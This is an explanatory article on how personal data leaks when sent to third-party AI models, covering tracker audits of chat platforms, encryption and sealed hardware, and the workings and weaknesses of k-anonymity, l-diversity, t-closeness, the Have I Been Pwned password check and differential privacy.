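# k-anonymity and differential privacy: limiting what leaks when data must reach a third-party model

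## Why some data has to leave, and what can leak

k-anonymity and differential privacy are two ways of limiting what a body of data reveals about the people in it. k-anonymity, which computer scientists worked out in the late 1990s, hides each person's record in a group of records that look alike. Differential privacy, which dates from 2006, adds randomness so that no one person's data can change a result very much. Both began with the problem of a hospital or government agency that wanted to give a file to researchers. The same problem now comes up whenever someone uses a third-party model, meaning an AI model run by someone other than the person or organisation whose data it receives. A doctor who pastes a referral letter into a chatbot gives the company behind it a patient's history. A bank that pays an AI company to sort complaints hands over its customers' letters.

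### Four routes to a third-party model

The most obvious route is the prompt, the text a user types, but a chat service sends more than the user sees. *Tracking Conversations* (Jazlan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the service combines each new prompt with the provider's instructions and the chat so far, then sends it all to a model on the provider's servers. A name in the first message is therefore sent again with the tenth message.

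Users also attach documents, or add worked examples to show the model what they want, such as twenty past insurance claims with the decision on each. This often puts people other than the user at risk. A claimant whose file serves as an example usually won't know that it left the insurer, and the model may repeat parts of it to whoever reads the answer.

Data can also leak through conversations that the provider stores. Language models keep nothing between requests (IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, calls them "stateless"), so the service around the model must have saved anything a chatbot appears to remember. A provider can then analyse millions of saved conversations to learn what people use the product for or to catch misuse, and it may publish the results.

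Finally, an organisation can supply records for training, which adjusts a model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to fit a body of text. A training record can affect every answer the model later gives to anyone, whereas a prompt affects one conversation. Models also sometimes reproduce training text word for word.

Who might learn something from the data depends on the route it takes. A prompt can expose it mainly to the provider, a published summary of conversations to the public, and a trained model to anyone who can query it. A protection that suits one route can be useless on another.

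### Keeping the data in

An organisation can avoid the provider by running an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, on its own machines. The best open-weight models are less capable than the best closed ones, but the gap is smaller than it used to be. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long before a given date a publicly available closed model had first matched the best open-weight models' scores on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI, using its own index, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months.

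For much office work, a lag of that size hardly matters. In *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI*, Gillin (2026) quotes the head of DevRev, which makes customer-support software, who says open-weight models are almost as accurate on business tasks as the leading closed ones. The claim is based on the vendor's own benchmark, but it is plausible for routine work.

Hardware is the bigger obstacle. Gillin reports that open-weight models range from under 1 billion parameters to nearly 3 trillion. At one byte per parameter, the largest would need more than 35 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre cards, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each, just to hold the model. A model that fits on a laptop will trail the frontier by much more than three months. Many firms therefore use open-weight models on somebody else's servers. Gillin reports that open-weight models' share of the traffic through the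 gateway run by Vercel, a cloud company, rose from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026. A model behind such a gateway is usually a third-party model like any other. Even a model that runs in-house leaves the data exposed to the organisation's own staff and to intruders, and if it searches the web or calls an outside service, the contents of its queries leave the organisation.

Another option is fully homomorphic encryption, which lets the provider run the model without ever holding the readable text. The user encrypts the prompt and keeps the key, the provider's server computes directly on the encrypted numbers, and the user decrypts the result. CKKS, the scheme best suited to language models, supports only approximate addition and multiplication (and some shuffling of values), so programmers have to replace the model's other functions with polynomials. Each multiplication also uses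 up part of the encrypted number's capacity for further computation, which the server must periodically restore with a slow operation called bootstrapping.

Encrypted computation is still slow, though much faster than it was. An earlier system, THOR, needed 602 seconds on one A100 graphics card to run BERT-Base, a small language model from 2018. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cut that to 24.6 seconds on one A100 and 4.94 seconds on eight H100s. With Llama-3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, it took 25.3 seconds on eight H100s to process 128 private tokens, roughly a hundred words, and 21.6 seconds on the fastest eight-card machine tested. Those times cover only reading the prompt, not generating an answer. Llama-3-8B is also the largest model tested in *Cachemir* (2026), a system for generating text under encryption. Encrypted computation may soon be practical for sorting short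 messages with a small model, but it is far from practical for models with hundreds of times as many parameters.

The provider still learns who is asking, when, and roughly how much text there is. A more distant worry is the encryption itself. The security of CKKS depends on Ring-LWE, a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that, at large sizes, attacks some versions of this problem much faster than experts had thought possible. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, wrote in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack falls far short of breaking the current US encryption standards built on lattices. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that even against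 the weakest of these standards, the attack would need far more than 2<sup>1000</sup> operations on a large quantum computer, which nobody has.

That estimate does not apply directly to encrypted prompts. According to CIRG, the speed-up appears as one size parameter in the scheme grows. The standards fix that parameter at 256, while You and colleagues' bootstrapping test used 65,536. CIRG gave no estimate for an attack at that size. The threat is theoretical for now, but a provider could keep encrypted prompts for years and wait for a better attack.

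Sealed hardware, which engineers call a trusted execution environment, is a compromise between speed and secrecy. The processor sets aside an area of memory that the machine's owner cannot read, and encrypts whatever leaves it. Before sending anything, the user's device obtains a signed report of which software is running inside and checks it against the expected version. The model then works on readable text within the sealed area, so it runs at close to normal speed, and a provider can offer its best model this way. The user still has to trust the chip maker and whoever inspected the software, and to trust that nobody with physical access to the machine will find a way to tap it. Outsiders can also still see the size and timing of the messages.

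Most people who use a chatbot don't run the model on their own hardware. They don't have the graphics cards, and they want the best model available. IMDEA Networks reports in *Your conversations with AI may not be as private as you think* that people share health, personal and professional matters with chatbots on the assumption that the conversation is private. Developers also have a motive to collect more data, because the prevailing wisdom, according to IAPP, is that a more private chatbot will be able to do less. IAPP leaves open whether this is true, but it is true for some requests, since nobody can get useful advice about a rash without describing it.

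### Where the data goes next

Data sent to a provider often reaches others too. In *Penny for Your Prompts*, Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2026) audited the websites of 42 chat platforms between 6 and 20 May 2026, looking for leaks through trackers. Trackers are pieces of code from advertising and analytics companies that a website loads into the visitor's browser. Of the platforms, 25 were general-purpose, including ChatGPT and Claude, and 17 served education, health or legal questions.

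On each general-purpose platform, the researchers opened an account if the site allowed it. They asked about the weather in a city, asked in a new chat for a dentist in a particular neighbourhood, and moved between the two chats. They asked the specialised platforms one bland question and one sensitive one, such as a question about symptoms of anxiety or about immigration status. Throughout, they recorded what the browser sent out and searched it for the prompts, the titles the platforms gave the chats, and the account's email address.

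| Platforms | Audited | Sent chat title to a tracker | Sent prompt word for word | Sent title or prompt, and also the email | One company received both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose | 25 | 13 | 4 | 11 | 8 |
| Education, health, legal | 17 | 8 | 5 | 8 | 7 |
| All | 42 | 21 | 9 | 19 | 15 |

An email address sent with a question identifies the person who asked it. On the education and legal platforms, the address was mostly sent as a hash, a scrambled string that is always the same for a given address. A company that already has the address can compute the same hash and match the two, so hashing does little to hide the user from a large advertiser. On the general-purpose platforms, Google received conversations most often, with Meta a distant second.

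These trackers seem to collect conversations as a side effect of ordinary analytics. Analytics code routinely collects a web page's title, which might name a type of shoe on a shop's site but on a chat platform is often a short summary of what the user asked. Bekos and colleagues re-examined nine of the leaking general-purpose platforms with a browser that logs every action of every script. All nine sent the title to a third party when the user returned to an earlier chat, and six had already sent the title or the prompt when the user submitted the question. On You.com, the prompt was part of the page's address, so any tracker that recorded the address received the whole prompt. On two platforms, Microsoft's Clarity, a tool that lets site owners replay a visitor's session, took the prompt from the input box before the chat had a title.

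In all these cases, the user's browser sent the text directly to the tracking company. Sealed hardware on the provider's server would not have prevented this, and neither would encrypted computation, because the page has to show the user readable text.

The counts come from free accounts used at a single location on the US east coast, with all tracking consent accepted. A user in Europe who refuses cookies might see fewer leaks, but the audit did not test this. The counts also cover only two weeks in May. ChatGPT and Grok had removed the trackers before the researchers submitted their paper, and TheLawGPT, a legal chatbot, fixed its leak after the researchers wrote to it. A separate audit of 20 chatbots by Jazlan and colleagues found 17 that shared data with at least one third party and 3 that exposed prompts in plain text, but no leak of content or identity in the chatbots' private modes.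 Leaks to trackers are therefore common but easy to stop. The provider's own access to the text is harder to remove, because the model has to process that text.

### A governor's hospital record

The usual vocabulary for such leaks comes from older cases, one of which illustrates nearly all of it. In the mid-1990s the Group Insurance Commission, a Massachusetts agency that bought health insurance for state employees, offered researchers free records of those employees' hospital visits. It had removed names, addresses and social security numbers. Names and social security numbers are *direct identifiers*, values that are enough on their own to identify a person. Governor William Weld assured the public that patients' privacy was safe.

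The records still contained each patient's ZIP code, birth date and sex. Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student, bought the voter list of Cambridge, where Weld lived, for 20 dollars. The list had the same three values beside each voter's name. By her account, six people on it shared Weld's birth date, three of them were men, and of those three only Weld lived in his ZIP code. She looked for that combination in the hospital file and found his record.

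ZIP code, birth date and sex are *quasi-identifiers*, details that don't identify a person on their own but can in combination. In *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (2000), Sweeney later estimated from census data that this combination singles out 87% of the US population. The reasons for Weld's hospital visits are a *sensitive attribute*, information he would have wanted to keep separate from his name. *Background knowledge* is whatever the recipient of data already knows from other sources. Sweeney's included the voter list and the fact that Weld lived in Cambridge. The commission had no control over the voter list and had apparently not considered it. *Re-identification* is working out whose record or text it is after the names have been removed, as Sweeney did.

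The commission could have made her search much harder by giving only the year of birth. But a researcher studying newborns would then have lost their age in days, which the study might depend on. *Utility* is how well protected data still serves its purpose. It means little without a stated test, such as whether the researcher reaches the same conclusion from the protected file as from the original.

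Prompts contain quasi-identifiers too, but in free text. A request for a dentist in a certain neighbourhood, a mention of twins and a complaint about an employer may each fit thousands of people, but together they fit perhaps only one. Software that strips out names will leave these details in place because no table column marks them as quasi-identifiers.

### What can leak

Sweeney identified Weld's record in the hospital file. Most people have this kind of leak in mind, but a fact about a person can leak even when no one can tell which record is his. Suppose another man in the file had shared Weld's ZIP code and birth date, and both men had been treated for the same heart condition. Sweeney could not have told which record was the governor's, but she would still have learned his diagnosis.

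Sometimes just knowing that a person is in the data reveals something private about them. Being one of the state's insured employees reveals little, but if the file had come from an addiction clinic, an outsider who could establish that someone was in it would have learned that they were a patient, without finding or reading their record. An AI model trained on the clinic's notes can leak the same fact if someone can tell from its answers that a certain patient's notes were in the training data.

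A protection may stop one of these leaks and leave another open, so anyone who calls data "anonymous" needs to specify which leak is ruled out and what background knowledge the recipient is assumed to have. Ruling out all three would mean sending nothing useful, because an answer that fits a person has to depend on facts about that person. People therefore disagree about how much leakage is acceptable, in what form and for what benefit. Under k-anonymity, data may be sent once every record shares its quasi-identifiers with at least k-1 others. Supporters of differential privacy would release a result if adding or removing one person's data could have changed its probability only within a fixed limit. Others would set no general rule and judge each disclosure by who receives the data, what that recipient could do with it and what the person gets in return.

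## Hiding each person in a crowd: k-anonymity

If three records in the hospital file had matched Governor Weld's quasi-identifiers, Sweeney could not have told which one was his. k-anonymity extends this protection to everyone in a file by requiring every combination of quasi-identifier values in it to appear at least k times, where the data holder sets k in advance.

### The definition and its assumptions

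In *Protecting Privacy when Disclosing Information* (1998), Samarati and Sweeney required that nobody who receives the data be able to match a record to fewer than k individuals. A hospital can't check this directly, because it would have to compare its file with every register and customer list in existence. But it can count the rows in its own file, so Samarati and Sweeney restated the requirement in terms of rows. They showed that k matching rows are enough to meet the original requirement under two conditions.

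k-anonymity hides a person only if the data holder has treated every column that recipients could look up elsewhere as a quasi-identifier. Sweeney (2002), in *k-anonymity*, concedes that data holders will sometimes misjudge this, and looks to policies, laws and contracts to protect people when they do. It also requires that nobody have more than one row. Otherwise, a patient whose three visits produced three matching rows could form a crowd of three on his own.

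The rule does not touch sensitive attributes such as a diagnosis. They stay exact, which is the point of releasing the file.

### From ten patients to three groups

Data holders achieve k-anonymity by *coarsening*, which makes values less exact, and *suppression*, which leaves out values or whole records. Suppose a hospital wants to give researchers this invented file, with k set to 3. The patient numbers are for reference here, and the hospital would not release them.

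| Patient | Age | Sex | ZIP code | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | F | 02138 | breast cancer |
| 2 | 34 | F | 02139 | thyroid cancer |
| 3 | 38 | F | 02134 | leukaemia |
| 4 | 42 | M | 02138 | epilepsy |
| 5 | 46 | M | 02139 | asthma |
| 6 | 48 | M | 02138 | gout |
| 7 | 52 | F | 02141 | type 2 diabetes |
| 8 | 55 | F | 02142 | type 2 diabetes |
| 9 | 58 | F | 02141 | type 2 diabetes |
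| 10 | 83 | M | 02139 | heart failure |

Samarati and Sweeney give each column a series of increasingly vague versions. Here, age can go from the exact figure to a 10-year band, then a 20-year band (20–39, 40–59 and so on), then a blank. ZIP codes can be cut from five digits to four or three, and sex is either given or left blank. The hospital is willing to leave out one patient in ten.

At the start, age alone singles out every patient. The hospital first replaces ages with 10-year bands, so researchers can no longer tell 31 from 38. This achieves little by itself, because six patients still have a unique combination of age band, sex and ZIP code, and each of the other four shares a combination with only one other patient.

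Next the hospital cuts the ZIP codes to four digits. Patients 1 to 9 now fall into three groups of three, but researchers can no longer compare neighbourhoods, for instance to find a local source of illness. The 83-year-old man still matches no one else, so the hospital removes his record. The data then has no patients over 60 and no cases of heart failure, because he was the only one of each.

| Age | Sex | ZIP code | Diagnoses in the group's three rows |
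|---|---|---|---|
| 30–39 | F | 0213* | breast cancer, thyroid cancer, leukaemia |
| 40–49 | M | 0213* | epilepsy, asthma, gout |
| 50–59 | F | 0214* | type 2 diabetes, type 2 diabetes, type 2 diabetes |

To keep him, the hospital would have had to blank the age column for all ten patients, because nobody else is in his 20-year band. Samarati and Sweeney describe a similar case, a file of eleven patients with k set at 2. Keeping one widow in the file meant coarsening almost every column, and without her they only needed to replace birth dates with birth years. They therefore prefer to suppress a few rows, up to a set limit, rather than make every row vaguer. But the suppressed rows belong to unusual people, so the remaining file is not a fair sample of the original.

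### Searching for the smallest loss

These ladders allow 4 × 2 × 3 = 24 versions of the file, few enough for a computer to try them all. Files with dozens of columns allow far too many. Datafly, a program that Sweeney developed in 1997, uses a shortcut:

1. Count how many rows share each combination of quasi-identifier values.
2. If the groups smaller than k contain more rows than the data holder is willing to lose, coarsen the column with the most distinct values by one step.
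3. Count again, and repeat until few enough rows are left in small groups.
4. Suppress those rows.

On the hospital's file, Datafly would generalize age first, because age has ten distinct values, while ZIP code has five and sex has two. Grouping the ages into four bands leaves ZIP code with the most values, so Datafly would generalize it next. One patient would still not be in a large enough group, so the program would drop his record. The result is the table above.

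The shortcut doesn't always work so well. If the patients had lived in only three ZIP codes (say 02138, 02139 and 02141), Datafly would have widened the four age bands to 20 years before it coarsened any ZIP code. The wider bands would have removed detail without making any group larger. Sweeney acknowledged in a second 2002 paper, *Achieving k-Anonymity Privacy Protection Using Generalization and Suppression*, that Datafly can distort data more than it needs to.

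Adam Meyerson and Ryan Williams proved in 2004 that finding the fewest cells to blank to make a file k-anonymous is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large file. Real files are often easier, and in 2005 Roberto Bayardo and Rakesh Agrawal found optimal k-anonymous versions of actual census data. In 2022, Aloni Cohen showed that when a result is optimal, the choice of what to coarsen can help an attacker recover the original values.

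The smallest loss also depends on what the data is for. Samarati and Sweeney suggest several measures, including the number of steps up the ladders and the number of rows suppressed, and leave the choice to whoever requests the data. They tested their program on the records of 265 patients, each of whom had a unique combination of ZIP code, birth date, sex and ethnicity. They set k at values from 3 to 30 and allowed the program to drop up to 27 patients. In their printed example, the program kept the year of birth and three digits of the ZIP code, and dropped a patient with an unusual ZIP code.

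They concluded that the loss was not severe, mainly because researchers tend to want the medical columns, which stay exact. That is reasonable for a study of hospital costs but less so for a study of ageing. They measured loss by counting steps on the ladders and rows kept, and did not test whether a researcher would reach the same conclusions from the coarsened file.

### What a recipient may still learn

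k-anonymity counts a certain amount of leakage as acceptable. Someone who knows a person's quasi-identifiers and nothing else must be unable to narrow that person down to fewer than k candidates. Suppose an employer knows that a 42-year-old man from ZIP code 02138 was a patient at the hospital. He finds three matching rows in the released file, and if he has no reason to prefer one, he has a one-in-three chance of choosing the right one. He can also rule out cancer and diabetes. The definition permits this, because it limits how well he can match a person to a row and sets no limit on what he learns about the group.

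Supporters of k-anonymity have good reasons for accepting that, because the published values remain true. A 42-year-old man listed as between 40 and 49 is described correctly, and every row still describes a real patient. If an auditor finds a suspicious bill in a coarsened file, the bill is real. Samarati and Sweeney contrast this with older techniques that swap values between records or add noise. They argue that data mining, cost analysis and retrospective research often need accurate individual records.

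The guarantee is also easy to explain without statistics. A hospital can tell a patient that at least two other people in the file look just like her. Anyone who has the file can check the claim by counting rows. The method uses no randomness, so the same file and settings always produce the same release. Many organisations already do something similar. Statistical offices routinely withhold table cells that count only a few people, and AI companies that sort users' chats into topics can require a minimum number of chats per topic. Such organisations would need little new mathematics or software to adopt k-anonymity.

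Samarati and Sweeney left open how large k should be. A hospital could reasonably choose 3 for a file that stays with one research team and 50 for one it posts online.

### When a group gives the diagnosis away

The three women in their fifties all have diabetes, so a neighbour who knows that a 55-year-old woman from ZIP code 02142 is in the file learns her diagnosis without knowing which row is hers. A larger k would not prevent this if everyone in the larger group also had diabetes.

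The usual repair is *l-diversity*. In its simplest form, every group must contain at least l different values of the sensitive attribute. With l set at 3, the hospital has to mix the women in their fifties with other patients. It can do that by using 20-year age bands, blanking the sex column and cutting the ZIP codes to three digits:

| Age | ZIP code | Diagnoses in the group |
|---|---|---|
| 20–39 | 021** | breast cancer, thyroid cancer, leukaemia |
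| 40–59 | 021** | epilepsy, asthma, gout, type 2 diabetes (3 patients) |

(It could also keep sex and blank age.) The neighbour can now only guess, and his best guess is still diabetes, which has an even chance of being right. The basic version of l-diversity counts the different values in a group but ignores how common each one is. A group of 100 people with 98 cases of diabetes, one of asthma and one of gout would still pass, though the neighbour would be right 98% of the time if he guessed diabetes. Stricter versions also require that no single value dominate.

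The younger group passes the test because it contains three different diagnoses, but all three are cancers. An employer who knows that a 34-year-old member of staff is in the file learns that she has cancer, and he may not need to know which kind. l-diversity doesn't account for breast cancer being more similar to leukaemia than to gout.

A second repair, *t-closeness*, requires the mix of sensitive values in each group to be close to the mix in the whole file. If P is the distribution of diagnoses in a group and Q is the distribution in the whole file, then D(P, Q) ≤ t must hold for every group, where t is a set limit. The distance D is usually the *earth mover's distance*, the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other. Moving probability between similar diagnoses takes less work than moving it between very different ones.

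If all cancers count as one diagnosis and everything else as another, the distance is the difference between the share of cancer patients in a group and in the whole file. Cancer accounts for 3 of the 9 patients in the file and all 3 in the younger group, so the distance is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. With t set at 0.2, the only version on the hospital's ladders that passes puts everyone in a single group with no age, no sex and a three-digit ZIP code. The hospital can then restore the 83-year-old man's record, since he no longer stands out, but researchers get only a list of ten diagnoses from one part of Massachusetts.

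The problem is usually less severe than in this ten-patient example. In a file of 100,000, a hospital could often find balanced groups while giving up much less detail. But t-closeness limits how much the diagnoses in one group can differ from those in another, and researchers often want the file to study such differences. If diabetes is more common among women in their fifties, a table that shows this also helps a neighbour guess whether a 55-year-old woman has it.

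### Two safe tables that expose one patient

Suppose the hospital settles for l-diversity and gives the two-group table to one research team. A second team then asks for the same data in 15-year age bands. The hospital again blanks sex, keeps three digits of the ZIP code and leaves out the 83-year-old.

| Release | Age | Diagnoses in the group |
|---|---|---|
| First | 20–39 | breast cancer, thyroid cancer, leukaemia |
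| First | 40–59 | epilepsy, asthma, gout, type 2 diabetes (3 patients) |
| Second | 30–44 | breast cancer, thyroid cancer, leukaemia, epilepsy |
| Second | 45–59 | asthma, gout, type 2 diabetes (3 patients) |

Each table is 3-anonymous, and every group contains at least three different diagnoses. But the employer of the 42-year-old man can look him up in both tables. The first narrows his diagnosis to epilepsy, asthma, gout or diabetes, and the second to epilepsy or one of three cancers. Only epilepsy is in both groups, so that must be his diagnosis. This is an *intersection attack*, and it requires only the two tables, the man's age and the knowledge that he was a patient.

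Every repair so far has the hospital check one table at a time, but this leak comes from the overlap between groups in two tables. The first release puts the man with patients aged 40 to 59, and the second puts him with patients aged 30 to 44. He is the only patient in both groups. A larger k would not rule this out, since two groups of a thousand people can also have just one member in common. The hospital also cannot choose an l or t for today's table that makes it safe against a table somebody will publish next year. A table that puts everyone in one group would add nothing to such an attack, but it would be nearly useless.

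k-anonymity has no way to add up what several releases reveal together. Sweeney showed the problem in 2002 with two 2-anonymous tables of the same twelve patients. When she matched their rows by medical complaint, two patients became unique. The same thing can happen when a hospital adds new patients to a file and releases it again. She suggested either basing every later release on the first, so that nothing in it is more exact than before, or treating all the columns already released, including the diagnosis, as quasi-identifiers. Either can work for a hospital that keeps track of its own releases, but both fail when the tables come from two hospitals that treated the same man and don't consult each other.

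### Checking a password with five characters

The same idea can protect a question instead of a file. Have I Been Pwned, a site run by the security researcher Troy Hunt, lets users check whether their password is in a huge collection of passwords from data breaches. Sending the password to the site would reveal it. Downloading the whole collection is possible but slow.

In 2018 Hunt introduced a method he had developed with Junade Ali, then an engineer at the internet company Cloudflare. The user's device computes a hash of the password, which is 40 hexadecimal characters long, and sends only the first five characters to the site. The site replies with the remaining 35 characters of every hash in its collection that starts with those five, along with the number of times each password has appeared in breaches. The device then searches the list for the rest of its own hash, which the site never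 receives.

Five hexadecimal characters allow 16<sup>5</sup> = 1,048,576 combinations, so the method divides the collection into that many buckets. In 2018 the average bucket held 478 passwords, the smallest 381 and the largest 584, according to Ali's *Validating Leaked Passwords with k-Anonymity*. Hunt's *2 Billion Email Addresses Were Exposed, and We Indexed Them All* (2025) reports that a batch of 625 million new passwords made the average bucket about 50% larger. That implies the collection grew from about 1.25 billion passwords to 1.9 billion, or roughly 1,800 per bucket, so the figure of about 800 in Have I Been Pwned's *API Documentation* is out of date. Hunt's *Understanding Have I Been Pwned's Use of SHA-1 and k-Anonymity* explains that five characters was a compromise, because four would have made each reply 16 times larger and six would have made each crowd 16 times smaller.

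The members of a crowd of 1,800 are far from equally likely. One bucket, 5BAA6, contains the hash of "password". A sample reply in oanor's *Password Breach Check API*, the documentation of a service built on Hunt's collection, lists 1,954 hashes in that bucket. "Password" had turned up in breaches more than 52 million times, while the other hashes visible in the sample had counts between 1 and 29. If someone who sends 5BAA6 has a leaked password, it is almost certainly "password". L-diversity is meant to repair this weakness, but Ali warned in 2018 that his method did not guarantee l-diversity.

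The five characters also help an attacker guess passwords that have never leaked. In *Protocols for Checking Compromised Credentials*, Li, Pal, Ali and colleagues (2019) simulated an attacker who controls the checking service, knows the user's username on another website and tries to log in there. Among users with no password in a known breach, the attacker guessed 71% of passwords within 1,000 tries, 12 times as many as without the five characters. Among users with a leaked password, the success rate rose from 56% to 83%.

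The gain is so large because the attacker can hash each guess in advance and discard any whose hash starts with the wrong five characters. Only about one guess in a million survives, so 1,000 tries cover as many guesses as a billion would have otherwise. Li and colleagues point out that they assumed the worst case. An attacker may be unable to connect a query to a username, especially when a website sends queries on behalf of all its users, and many sites lock an account after a few failed attempts.

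Hunt is more confident about a similar check for email addresses, which sends six characters of the address's hash. He argues that the six characters reveal nothing useful because the other 34 remain unknown, leaving 16<sup>34</sup> possible hashes. But almost none of those hashes belong to an address that anyone uses. Suppose a company with 5,000 employees checks one employee's address through its paid account, and the service has the staff list. The service could hash all 5,000 addresses and compare them with the six characters. There are 16<sup>6</sup>, or about 16.8 million, possible prefixes, so the chance that any colleague shares the employee's prefix is only about 1 in 3,400, and the service could almost certainly identify the employee.

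Repeated queries can undo the protection too. The site's documentation warns that when a website checks a password after every keystroke, as some do, someone who sees all the requests may be able to work out the password. The first request covers only the first character typed. A keyboard offers only about a hundred possibilities, so five characters of the hash almost always reveal which one it was. The next request then reveals the second character, and so on. Each request alone matches a large bucket of hashes, but combining the requests reveals the password, much as combining the hospital's two tables exposed the man with epilepsy.

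Li and colleagues proposed spreading common passwords over many buckets, so that no bucket points strongly to one password. In their tests, this cut the attacker's advantage from a factor of 12 to a factor of 2, but raised the data needed for each check from 32 to 558 kilobytes. Both versions depend on a service that can send back a whole bucket of ready-made answers and let the user pick one. A chatbot has no such list, so it would have to answer all 1,800 prompts to hide one among them this way.

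## Limiting what one person's data can change: differential privacy

The hospital's two tables exposed the man with epilepsy, even though each was 3-anonymous. Ideally, a stronger rule would protect people whatever the recipient already knows and however many other tables exist. Two results from the early 2000s limit how close any rule can come to this, and differential privacy grew out of both.

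### A useful release always teaches something

In 1977 the Swedish statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that nobody should be able to learn anything about a person from published statistics that they couldn't have learned without them. Dwork proved in *Differential Privacy* (2006) that no useful release can meet this goal. In her example, someone knows that the radio presenter Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. Once a statistical office publishes average heights by nationality, that person can work out Gross's exact height, even if she isn't in the data.

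*The Promise of Differential Privacy* (Dwork, 2011) gives a later example, closer to medical research, in which a study finds that smoking causes cancer. Mary smokes, so her insurance premiums rise. The study has harmed her, but it would have harmed her just as much if she had refused to take part. It may also help her if it persuades her to stop smoking. The researchers could prevent the harm only by withholding the finding that the study was meant to produce.

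*On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* (Dwork and Naor, 2010) gives the full general proof, which applies to any release from which readers learn something new. In the proof, someone who has seen the data scrambles a secret about one patient, using the answers in the release as the key, and gives the scrambled secret to an attacker. It looks like random characters until the release provides the key. Dwork and Naor concede that this attacker is "arguably contrived", and in real life an accomplice who knew the secret could simply pass it on. The proof rules out an absolute promise, but doesn't show how often ordinary statistics do harm.

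### Too many accurate answers reveal the file

In 2003 the computer scientists Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim found a more practical limit. They considered a file that holds one secret about each person, a yes or a no. An attacker may name any group of people and ask how many of them have a yes. The *curator*, who holds the data, adds error to each answer, up to a fixed amount E.

Suppose the attacker asks how many people in each possible group have a yes, and every answer is within E of the true count. He then searches for any file that fits all the answers to within E. The file he finds must be nearly right. Some people may have a yes in the real file but a no in his. For that group, the true count is its full size and the count in his file is zero. Both are within E of the answer he received, so the group has at most 2E members. The same reasoning limits the opposite mistake to 2E people,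 so his file has at most 4E mistakes in total. If the file covers 10,000 people and E is 25, he gets at least 99% of the secrets right.

Dinur and Nissim also found an attack that a computer can run, with far fewer questions than the impossible task of asking about every group that can be drawn from 10,000 people. It works as long as the errors are well below the square root of the number of people (here 100). Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (2006), describe the outcome as an almost exact copy of the file, with perhaps 0.01% of the entries wrong. A curator who limits the number of questions can add much less error, often less than the chance variation in a sample of that size.

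### The definition

Nissim wrote the 2006 paper with Dwork and two others. They replaced Dalenius's comparison, between a world with the release and a world without it, with a more modest one. They compared a release that uses a person's data with the same release made without that data. Mary's premiums rise whether or not the study uses her data, so on this view the study has not violated her privacy.

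Let x be a file, and let x′ be the same file with one person's data added or removed. Let M be a procedure that uses randomness to turn a file into a published result, and let S be any set of possible results, such as "a count above 130". M satisfies *ε-differential privacy* if, for every such pair of files and every S,

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> × Pr[M(x′) ∈ S]

Pr is the probability over the random choices inside M, because the files are fixed. e is about 2.718, and the data holder chooses ε (epsilon), which is never negative. At ε = 0, the result cannot depend on the data. At ε = 0.1, no result can be more than 1.11 times as likely with Mary's data as without it, and at ε = 1 the limit is 2.72. The two files can swap places, so the same limit applies to results that her data makes less likely.

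A procedure that uses the data must also use randomness to meet this definition. The hospital's k-anonymous table doesn't meet it. If one more woman in her thirties had visited the hospital, the first group would have had four rows instead of three. The procedure is therefore certain to produce the published table from the actual file but can't produce it from the file with her added, which violates the definition for every value of ε.

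Some researchers let x′ differ from x by a replaced record instead of an added or removed one. Replacing a record amounts to removing one and adding another, so a procedure with ε = 1 under the definition above may have ε = 2 under theirs. Two values of ε are directly comparable only if they are based on the same definition.

A looser version of the definition, now the most common, adds a small allowance δ (delta):

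Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> × Pr[M(x′) ∈ S] + δ

The allowance, δ, lets a procedure break the e<sup>ε</sup> limit on rare occasions. Data holders accept it because it permits bell-curve noise and gives a smaller total ε across many releases. But δ has to be tiny, because a procedure that publishes each patient's complete record with probability δ satisfies this version even at ε = 0. With 10,000 patients and δ at 1 in 10,000, it would expose one patient on average.

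In the journal version of the 2006 paper, Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2017) reject this kind of "lottery" and want δ to be much smaller than 1/n, where n is the number of people in the file. *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy* (2008) proves that the looser version still protects people whatever else an attacker knows, but its bound is useful only if δ is well below 1/n<sup>2</sup>, which for 10,000 patients is 1 in 100 million.

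### The limit as odds

It is easier to judge ε as a limit on how far an attacker's suspicion can grow. Suppose an employer thinks there is a 1% chance that a certain woman is in an addiction clinic's file, which is odds of 1 to 99. When the clinic publishes a statistic, Bayes' rule tells the employer to multiply those odds by a ratio: the probability of that result if she is in the file, divided by its probability if she isn't. Differential privacy caps this ratio at e<sup>ε</sup>, so

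posterior odds ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> × prior odds

At ε = 1, the employer's odds can rise to at most 2.72 to 99, a probability of about 2.7%. At ε = 8, they can rise to 2,981 to 99, or about 97%.

| ε | e<sup>ε</sup> | Highest level a 1% suspicion can reach | Highest level a 50% suspicion can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 1.1% | 52% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 2.7% | 73% |
| 2 | 7.39 | 6.9% | 88% |
| 4 | 54.6 | 36% | 98% |
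| 8 | 2,981 | 97% | 99.97% |

These are upper limits, and a real employer might learn far less. But at ε = 8 the guarantee allows an employer to become nearly certain. *Setting the Privacy Budget in Differential Privacy* (2026) proposes that data holders first decide what odds they are willing to accept, then calculate ε from those odds.

The guarantee limits how much a belief can change, not the belief itself, because a data holder cannot control what an employer already suspects. *Bounds on the Posterior-to-Prior Ratios for Inclusion Belief under Bounded Differential Privacy* (2026) defends this choice by arguing that a data holder deciding whether to publish needs to know the size of the change, since publishing adds negligible risk if the change is negligible.

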